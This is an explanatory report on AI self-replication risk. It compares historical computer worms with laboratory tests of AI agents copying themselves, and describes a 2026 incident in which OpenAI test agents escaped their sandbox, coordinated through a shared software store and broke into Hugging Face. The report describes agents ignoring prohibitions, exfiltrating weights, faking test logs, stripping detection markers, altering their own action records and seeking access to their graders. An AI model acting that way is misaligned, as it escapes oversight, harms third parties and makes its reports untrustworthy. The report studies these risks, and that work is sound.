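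WannaCry, a worm released on 12 May 2017, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) says it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, the worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS). Another 46 trusts were not counted as infected but reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Every infected NHS organisation was running Windows systems that were unpatched or no longer supported by Microsoft, although the NHS's technology body had sent alerts about the patch in March and April.

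Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped most of the damage from WannaCry. The worm checked whether a certain web address was live and did not encrypt files if it was, so registering the address for a small fee acted as a kill switch. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, puts the registration about seven hours into the attack, when WannaCry had infected some 230,000 machines. Nobody outside the group that made WannaCry knows why the check was there. Hutchins has said that signs in the code suggest the worm got out slightly earlier than its makers intended.

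NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Its makers aimed it at Ukraine, where a government official said it wiped a tenth of all computers. It displayed a ransom message, but victims could not recover their files. It also spread well beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had the Ukrainian accounting program that carried the worm on one computer in its Ukrainian office. The worm spread from that computer and nearly destroyed all of Maersk's data worldwide. One backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

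NotPetya spread within networks but not from one network to the next, so it probably stopped when it ran out of machines in the networks it had entered. No single act ended it the way the kill switch ended WannaCry. The usual count of about 670,000 infections rests on weak evidence. It starts from one anonymous expert's estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine, based on clean-up work at several large firms, and scales that up using a company's estimate that Ukraine had 75% of the total.

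### The arithmetic of spread

A standard equation describes how a worm spreads when each copy looks for new machines at random:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here *I* is the number of infected machines at time *t*, and *N* is the number the worm can infect. The constant *b* is the number of new infections each infected machine causes per unit of time while nearly all the others are clean. dI/dt is the rate at which *I* grows. The bracket is the share of vulnerable machines the worm has not yet infected. It starts close to 1, so early growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/b. Once the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines, each infected machine causes new infections at half the original rate, and growth stops as *I* approaches *N*.

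In an earlier report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues gave Slammer's doubling time as 8.5 seconds. That makes *b* about 0.08 per second, or one new infection per machine every 12 seconds. Sixteen doublings turn one infected machine into 65,536, so reaching 75,000 takes slightly more:

16.2 doublings × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds, or about 2.3 minutes

This calculation leaves out the bracket. With the bracket included and *N* set to 75,000, the equation predicts that the worm would reach 90% of the machines after about 2.7 minutes. Both figures are consistent with the 10 minutes that Moore and colleagues reported, but the real outbreak was slower than the equation predicts because the copies competed for bandwidth. Early on, each copy tried an average of 4,000 addresses per second. At that rate, 75,000 copies would have tried 300 million per second, but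 the measured peak, reached after about three minutes, was around 55 million. The slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* say that only the first 40 seconds or so looked like a classic outbreak. The 2.3 minutes is therefore an idealised minimum.

The same figures provide a rough check on the doubling time. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, about one in 57,000 random attempts would hit one. At 4,000 attempts per second, *b* is 0.07 and the doubling time is 10 seconds. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000 vulnerable machines, which fits the researchers' view that their count was too low.

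WannaCry's figures are less consistent. Halstead and Righetti give a doubling time of about 1.2 hours. Seven hours is just under six doublings, so one infected machine would become about 57, not 230,000. Either the worm started on about 4,000 machines at once, or it spread much faster at first. The discrepancy matters because some of the estimates of what WannaCry might have done assume that this doubling time would have continued.

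### Why a large AI model would spread differently

A self-copying AI model would have to move far more data than Slammer did. As an illustration, suppose that the model's files take up 500 gigabytes and that each copy has a connection of 1 gigabit per second. A byte is eight bits, so one transfer takes

500 × 8 ÷ 1 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

Slammer's packet would cross the same line in about three millionths of a second. If each copy of the model sent one new copy at a time, and every copy started working immediately, the number of copies would double every 67 minutes. The table compares this with the worms, assuming each doubling time stays constant.

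| Program | Doubling time | Time from one machine to 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| Code Red, an earlier worm (2001) | 37 minutes | 10 hours |
| 500-gigabyte model (illustration) | 67 minutes at best | 18 hours |
| WannaCry (2017) | 1.2 hours | 19 hours |

So copying time alone would not make a large model spread more slowly than WannaCry. Hardware is the bigger obstacle. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry could have infected around 400 million computers if nobody had installed the patch. Most of those could not run a 500-gigabyte model at a useful speed. A working copy would need at least seven data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and few organisations own machines with that many. *N* in the equation would therefore be a tiny fraction of its value for an ordinary worm. The owners would also have a good chance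 of noticing that their expensive hardware was running something they hadn't asked for.

The transfer time depends on the connection speed and the model's size. It would take 11 hours over a 100-megabit line and 40 seconds over a 100-gigabit link inside a data centre. Sending a 5-gigabyte model over the original line would also take 40 seconds. A model of that size fits on many home computers, though it would be much less capable.

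In partial self-replication, only the scaffold spreads and the model stays where it is. The scaffold is small and almost any computer can run it, so both *b* and *N* return to roughly their values for an ordinary worm. The bottleneck is then the hardware that runs the model. If that hardware can serve 1,000 copies at a time, 75,000 copies would spend almost 99% of their time waiting. Whoever runs that hardware could also cut off the copies, much as one web address disabled WannaCry. That is reassuring if the host is a company that can be contacted, but less so if the model is running on a machine that nobody has identified.

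### What the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of either could have caused about $100 billion. They made these estimates for a model of future risk and acknowledge that the figures are rough.

The NotPetya figure has the best evidence behind it. It comes mainly from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up the $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They then compared those companies' customers and suppliers with similar unaffected firms, which suggested another $7.3 billion of lost revenue. The estimate may be too high, since some of the lost sales presumably went to competitors or happened later, or too low, since the study left out governments and every company in Ukraine. A different method, starting from the Ukrainian finance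 minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's output, gives $2.6 billion worldwide. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

Halstead and Righetti found no systematic estimate of WannaCry's cost, so they made their own. They got an upper limit of $4 billion by multiplying 230,000 infections by NotPetya's cost per infection, about $17,000. They got roughly $1 billion by scaling up from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million. The National Audit Office had reported that the Department of Health did not know the cost, and the government later estimated it at £92 million for the NHS, about 15 times the study's figure. Any error in the hospital figure changes the $1 billion global estimate in the same proportion.

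The $100 billion figure is a judgement made after several methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 150. Replacing 5% of the world's computers, the share that NotPetya reportedly destroyed in Ukraine, would cost $25 billion. Applying Ukraine's reported loss of output to the whole world gives $408 billion. Another estimate, $3.9 trillion, assumes that WannaCry kept doubling for another 13 hours, with no patches or kill switch, and infected every vulnerable machine.

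There are good reasons to doubt the top of that range. People would have disconnected and repaired machines as the worm spread, and its growth would have slowed as it ran out of targets. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has already closed after losing a tenth of its computers loses much less when the rest fail. Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, which assume slower spread and a lower cost per machine, came to between $85 billion and $193 billion, and they lowered the final estimate considerably. That estimate is also for 2017, and the same worm would do less damage today, since Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users whom WannaCry had infected.

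Damage figures for older worms are less reliable. Estimates for the SoBig worm in testimony and documents at one congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For Morris's worm, GAO reported an estimate of $100,000 to $10 million, while *Viruses* (Zalud, 1989), a trade-magazine article, gave $96 million. NotPetya very likely cost billions of dollars, since a handful of companies reported almost two billion between them. The other totals are better treated as order-of-magnitude guesses.

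### Software that chooses its own steps

All four worms followed fixed instructions. Their creators chose in advance how they would break into machines, so the number of vulnerable machines was largely set at release and could only fall as people installed patches. Every copy also had the same weaknesses, so once somebody understood one copy of Slammer, the same filter worked everywhere.

An AI agent can choose each step based on the result of the last one, so *b* and *N* could both change during an outbreak. If people fixed one flaw and the agent found another, *N* would rise again. No past worm did this, so the history of worms cannot show how often an agent would succeed. It also cannot show how often an AI system would start spreading unasked, because each of these outbreaks began with a person's decision.

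Adaptability would slow an agent down, however. Slammer could try 4,000 addresses per second because each try required almost no computation. An agent that made one attempt per minute, choosing addresses at random as Slammer did, would need about 40 days to find a single vulnerable machine. It would have to choose its targets far better, which is plausible, since even Morris's worm looked up nearby computers in the files of the machines it had entered. An agent might also notice that it was overloading a network and slow down. That would reduce the accidental damage, but it would also prevent the overload that alerted people in 1988 and 2003.

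We can learn more from past worms about the weaknesses of networks than about the software that might attack them. Patches for the flaws behind Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya were available before any of them appeared, but many machines did not have them. Unpatched machines are vulnerable whatever is attacking them. Worms have also disrupted the response to them. In 1988 congestion caused by the worm held up the warning about it, and in 2017 hospitals lost their email when they most needed it. Anyone trying to shut down a spreading AI system over the network it was using would face the same problem.

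Developers of AI agents could also make some of the worm makers' mistakes. Morris tried to limit his worm's spread but misjudged how often copies would meet. NotPetya's makers aimed at one country and hit companies around the world. Both limits depended on guesses about how connected machines would behave, and a developer who sets limits for an AI agent has to make similar guesses.

Famous worms are an unrepresentative sample. The main catalogue that Halstead and Righetti use includes an attack only if some public source claimed more than $800 million of damage. It leaves out worms that did little damage, so it cannot show what share of escapes turn into disasters. The catalogue is also dated, since 13 of its 17 worms appeared before 2005, when email filters were poor and many people never updated Windows.

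## Laboratory tests of self-copying and self-improving AI

Researchers test whether AI systems could choose their own steps and start spreading unasked, neither of which any past worm did. They mostly test the two separately. Some tests measure ability, meaning whether an AI system can copy or improve itself if it tries. Others measure inclination, meaning whether it tries without being told to. A system would need both to spread on its own, and a high score on one is little evidence of the other.

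### Copying on instruction

The best-known early tests came from Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model a command line and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine. With so few trials, five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

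The task was also easier than it sounds because each agent started in a folder containing its own model files and code, so it mainly had to work out how to start them a second time. In the counted trials the copy ran on the same machine, although an earlier trial had copied a system between two connected computers. In one of the failed trials, the agent identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the one running its own model.

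A few months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models, again with ten trials each. This time the agent had to log in to obtain a fresh virtual machine, transfer its files there, install missing software and start the copy. Eleven models managed this at least once, and the best did so in 70% of trials. The smallest of the eleven had about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. The prompt supplied the login details, and the new machine belonged to the researchers, so the agents did not have to break into anything.

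Pan and colleagues also tested an agent without explicitly telling it to copy itself. The agent had orders to maintain "the system's persistent operation" during an upgrade, and it read a notice that the upgrade would permanently shut it down. It copied itself to another machine. This was one reported success with one model, and an order to keep running through a shutdown is close to an order to make a copy.

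*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, splits self-replication into four skills: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running. The institute tested five models on 20 families of tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions were used. Models could rent servers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to build copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

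"At least once in ten attempts" is a generous standard. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of single attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An agent that needed four such skills in a row would succeed about once in 50,000 tries with one attempt at each skill, and about 6% of the time with ten attempts at each. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can fail and try again, and on a real network a failed attempt may alert somebody. *RepliBench* scored the skills separately and did not test whether models could combine them.

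### Breaking in first

Tests in 2026 added the step the Fudan researchers had left out. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a web server, find login details there and install a working copy of a model. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre graphics processor, did this in 16 of 48 runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. However, those two were installing a Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because they had no access to their own weights.

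These rates leave out refusals, which were common for some models. The larger Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs. It succeeded in 19% of the runs where it cooperated, but in only 7% of all runs.

Breaking into the target was easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 and produced 29 working copies. The improvement, which a test of hacking alone would have missed, was almost entirely in routine system administration, such as moving very large files and getting software to run.

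Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first prompt. In a larger set of trials with Qwen3.5-122B, which gives a better idea of reliability, the third link in the chain succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs in which the model did not refuse. At that rate, a copy would need about 16 attempts, on average, to make one more copy. It could still spread if it found that many suitable targets before somebody shut it down.

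Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also gave the agent the target's location. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable hardware, which they did not test.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most resembles a real worm, reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. In each of 15 runs, they released an agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, set up to resemble a company's, and let it run for seven days. The agent used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre graphics processor. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

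Only 44% of individual attempts gained full control of a machine, and most failures came from errors in code the agent had written. Several copies could keep trying to take over a machine after others had failed, which made up for the failed attempts.

Guan and colleagues also added three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, to test whether the agent was limited to flaws known in advance, as Slammer and WannaCry were. With access to published information about those flaws, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm of this kind could therefore gain new targets as people disclose new flaws, and patching any one flaw would not stop it.

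However, it would be far slower than Slammer. The agent took about five days to reach half the network, and the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first rather than exponentially.

The set-up helped the agent. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and was reachable from every other, and none ran antivirus software or monitoring. The researchers supplied ready-made tools for copying and starting the agent, because it often made mistakes without them. They also ran the language model on a shared pool of processors, so in the main runs the agent copied only its scaffold, not the model. In a separate test, it copied the model as well in 69% of 32 attempts. But the researchers deliberately gave the agent no way to hide, and a real attacker would probably want one.

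All of these tests relied on hardware that most computers lack. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) looked at cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. In their tests at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps for self-replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, could complete the whole process, although Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the testers had removed some security steps.

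Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, which is a fairly short extrapolation. Spreading through household devices would put many more machines within reach but slow the spread to a doubling time of days. At three days per doubling, going from one device to 75,000 would take about seven weeks. Defenders would have much more time than they had against Slammer, but they couldn't switch the system off from any single place.

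### What the researchers supplied

The success rates are hard to compare because the agents started from such different positions.

| Test | What the agent received | What it had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Its own files, on the same machine | Start a second copy | 9 of 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Its own files and a login for a new machine | Transfer, install and start a copy | 70% of trials |
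| *RepliBench*, 2025 | A separate starting point for each skill | One skill at a time | Better than even odds in ten attempts on 15 of 20 task families |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | The address of an undefended server with suitable hardware | Break in, then install and start a copy | 81% with another model's files, 33% with its own |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Copying tools and a network where every machine had a flaw | Find flaws, break in and start copies | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
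| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | A simplified task without some security steps | The whole process on cheap devices | Completed by GLM-5.2 and stronger models |

To survive on real networks, an agent would also have to find vulnerable machines among many patched ones, evade monitoring, and keep running after the owners noticed something was wrong. The more steps a task requires, the less likely an agent is to complete it. An agent that is 90% reliable at each of ten steps completes all ten only 35% of the time, and it never finishes if there is one step it cannot do.

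Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder, longer than the seven days each run of the worm experiment lasted. The worm left obvious traces, so a well-monitored network would probably have caught it sooner, but many networks are not well monitored.

Models are also improving quickly. According to Air and colleagues, success on the AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The newest models in their own study date from early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Current models would therefore probably exceed the published success rates in the same set-ups, though the tested models would probably have done worse on a defended network.

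### Copying without instruction

Testing whether a model is inclined to copy itself is harder, because the tester has to create a situation in which copying would be useful without asking for it. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of an online service that was receiving too many requests. An agent could relieve the load by running more copies of itself, and three in total were enough. The instructions didn't mention copying. The researchers tested each of 21 models ten times in each scenario and recorded how often it made more copies than it needed.

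Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial of this scenario. Qwen made an average of 6.6 new copies and always made more than necessary, while Claude made two and never exceeded the necessary number. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that the rate of successful copying is a poor guide to risk, since it was the same for both models. They also report that more than half of the models had a strong tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

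"Uncontrolled self-replication" is a strong term for what happened. The agents had permission to manage the service, and adding copies with a single command was a normal way to do that. Running seven copies when three were enough was wasteful, but a cautious human administrator might have done the same. The agents could do all of this without leaving the system they were managing.

In a more worrying variation of the experiment, the researchers explicitly forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, a rule that conflicted with their task of relieving the load. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped completely. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials. It never made more copies than the task needed, so its rate of excessive copying stayed at zero even though it ignored a direct prohibition.

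Models have also tried to copy their weights when researchers gave them a reason. In a 2024 experiment described by Air and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. This is good evidence that a situation can trigger the behaviour, but weak evidence of how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

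The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose. This is only partly reassuring, because laboratory tests of a realistic size could easily miss a rare tendency. A thousand runs without an attempt would show only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and companies run agents far more than a thousand times. If agents made an attempt once in a million sessions, and one attempt in a hundred succeeded, a hundred million sessions would produce one escape on average.

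### Agents that improve themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, tested whether a coding agent can improve by rewriting its own scaffold. The researchers began with one simple agent. In each round, the system picked an agent from its collection, examined tasks it had failed, proposed a change to its code, and tested the result on programming problems. The system kept new versions that still worked, including mediocre ones, because a mediocre version sometimes led to a better one.

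After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a test set drawn from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20% at the start. Its score on another programming benchmark rose from 14% to 31%. Versions of the experiment without self-modification, or without the collection of earlier agents, improved less. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from making better use of its existing abilities. The experiment supports the claim that AI systems can improve their own software, but provides little evidence on whether each improvement makes the next one easier, which the runaway argument requires.

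Some of the agents also cheated. One produced a fake log of running and passing tests. The researchers then rewarded versions that did this less, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the problem, even though its instructions forbade this. The researchers could trace the change because they had kept a record of every version. This happened inside a sandbox and damaged nothing, but it is a clear small-scale example of an improvement process weakening the check on itself.

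Self-improvement can make agents less safe even without cheating. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that learn from their own experience through further training, stored memories, new tools or changes to how they organise their work. One coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it had accumulated memories of earlier work, though no one had tried to make it more compliant. The paper also describes a customer-service agent that learned from its records that refunds were associated with high ratings, and began offering refunds that customers had not asked for.

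The drop in refusals mainly matters for misuse, since a person still has to make the harmful request. The refund example is closer to a rogue AI system, because the agent gave away its employer's money unasked. In both cases the model's parameters could remain unchanged after the developer tested them for safety. A safety test at release may therefore become outdated even if nobody decides to change the agent.

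AI companies now do something similar on a much larger scale, but with people involved and without the controls of an experiment. Fortune (2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. This is stronger evidence of higher output than of self-improvement, because the amount of code is a poor measure of how much better the next model will be, and the company was also spending more on staff and computing power.

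### Reward-seeking as a motive

None of the experiments so far explains what would motivate an AI system to overstep its limits, though the study of reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues comes closest. On its own, the promise-breaking result for OpenAI's o3 might only show that later versions were better at absorbing the contents of the invented documents.

To check this, the researchers used trivial choices with no right answer, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. They trained 36 copies of each of four saved versions of o3 on documents in which two of four authorities favoured opposite choices. The four were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Later versions of o3 sided increasingly with the grader against each of the others. Behaviour changed comparatively little across versions when the documents set two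 of the other authorities against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more sensitive to authority or better at absorbing documents.

In a second test, where the late version could complete its task only by falsifying reports, its honesty also depended on the grader. In some of the researchers' tests, versions of o3 searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of runs, a modest form of seeking access that the task didn't call for.

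Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. With this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat on particular tasks seems to have made both models more inclined to follow graders' preferences in general.

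The o3 results come from one training run of one model family, the tasks were mostly short, and OpenAI did not release these versions of o3. The method will also only work for a limited time, because a model that recognised the implanted beliefs could hide its real preferences. Some models already treat a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and side with the user for that reason.

This study did not involve a network. It provides evidence that training can produce a model that prioritizes its score over its developers' wishes. Such a model would overstep wherever it predicted that doing so would score well. The study provides no evidence that a model would have spreading as a goal.

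### The objection that the models were told to do it

Critics of the self-copying tests often respond that the models did what they were told. The Fudan researchers prompted their models to replicate, and Palisade Research told its agents to break in for its 2026 hacking study. A program that follows instructions is under control by any normal definition, so the critics see no rogue behaviour in these results.

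This is true, and headlines about AI "escaping" in such tests are misleading. But a test of ability has to include the instruction, because otherwise a failure could mean either that the model couldn't copy itself or that it had no reason to. Engineers likewise test how hot a boiler can get before it bursts without claiming that anyone plans to heat it that far. Someone other than a researcher could also give the instruction. A person might release a self-copying agent and lose control of it, as Morris did with his worm, and it would then hardly matter whether the agent would have copied itself without being told to.

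The stronger version of the objection is that an 81% success rate in self-copying tests cannot be turned into a risk estimate without knowing how often agents would try to copy themselves. The tests measure how often attempts succeed under easy conditions. Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents would try. Researchers have a few results from situations designed to provoke copying, and the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests.

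A more informative test would give agents ordinary work on a realistic, defended network, leave them a way to escape, and measure how often they took it and how far they got. Such a test would be expensive, and dangerous if the containment failed. The AI Security Institute accidentally came close to running one in 2026, when its agents strayed from a cybersecurity exercise to real targets.

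## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026

OpenAI had a much larger accident of this kind in July 2026. Tens of thousands of its agents were taking a cybersecurity test in what the company believed was an isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

Most of what outsiders know comes from three accounts. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside view of what the agents did and why.

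### The test

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. Each task gives an agent a target program and a particular flaw. The agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target protects. Agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for these runs to measure the most its models could do.

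Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store, which ran on a product called Artifactory. All the agents in these runs used the same store, and it was one of the few things they could reach outside their sandboxes.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

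### Two months of warnings

The incident began during training on 8 May, when an agent could not open online documents it needed for a spreadsheet task. It tried to reach the internet through the software store and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents soon found notes like this and added their own, so the store became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access around the same time.

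On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use made the store fail.

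The failure led to a more serious investigation. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it, and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

This repair addressed a software flaw but did not change the agents' behaviour. They still had the same kinds of task and a shared store. Agents reached the public internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July, and were posting on a new message board by that afternoon.

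### The attack

The most important board started late that evening, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work and developed rules about who could change shared files. While it was active, one agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments. Some agents also altered parts of the records of their own actions, apparently as small tests.

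On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects and joined in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine for the first time. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers (live servers that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

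Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. That rate can't be applied to OpenAI's agents in general, because OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands and most never used the board. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. The true percentages are probably lower, since 20,000 is the smallest number that "tens of thousands" allows. A small share of OpenAI's agents was therefore enough to cause the incident.

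The attack slowed at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, because the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It is unclear how far the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

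The known damage was mostly theft of data. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. An agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the proposal closed without taking effect. The agents had also taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

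### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. It then tried to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the leading commercial models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours. It said the work would usually take days. In its disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model it was or whose.

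OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its own data.

By then, the agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the software store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents read 956 stored secrets in the next few hours, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken some of the same credentials. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief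 executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The alert of 19 July came nearly eight days after the agents' first command on a Hugging Face machine and 22 days after the alert of 27 June, and it concerned a different break-in. Nobody had time to respond to Slammer, but OpenAI had weeks. Its staff saw much of the activity as it happened but did not recognise how dangerous it was.

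### What the agents were after

Early reports assumed that the agents were trying to get the test answers, and OpenAI still describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to get information about the scorer, the program that would grade their work.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool that check. Some hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked.

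The agents broke into Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

The evidence about motives comes from the models' chains of thought, the notes they write while working through a problem. The investigators had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive it found.

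| What the agent wanted, or why it joined | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned it the work | 25 |
| To reset its target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

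These counts hardly separate the top two motives. The investigators base their conclusion on a further judgement about each agent's primary motive. They judged that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records. They did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. But there is a good argument for their conclusion, because many of these agents were already confident that their task had no solution and so had little reason to try to steal one.

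The third row shows that two-thirds of the agents wanted access that might be useful for something later, often with no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. The argument from instrumental goals predicts this behavior. The finding is weaker evidence that the agents would have kept gathering access after passing the test, since hardly any of them thought they were in a position to pass.

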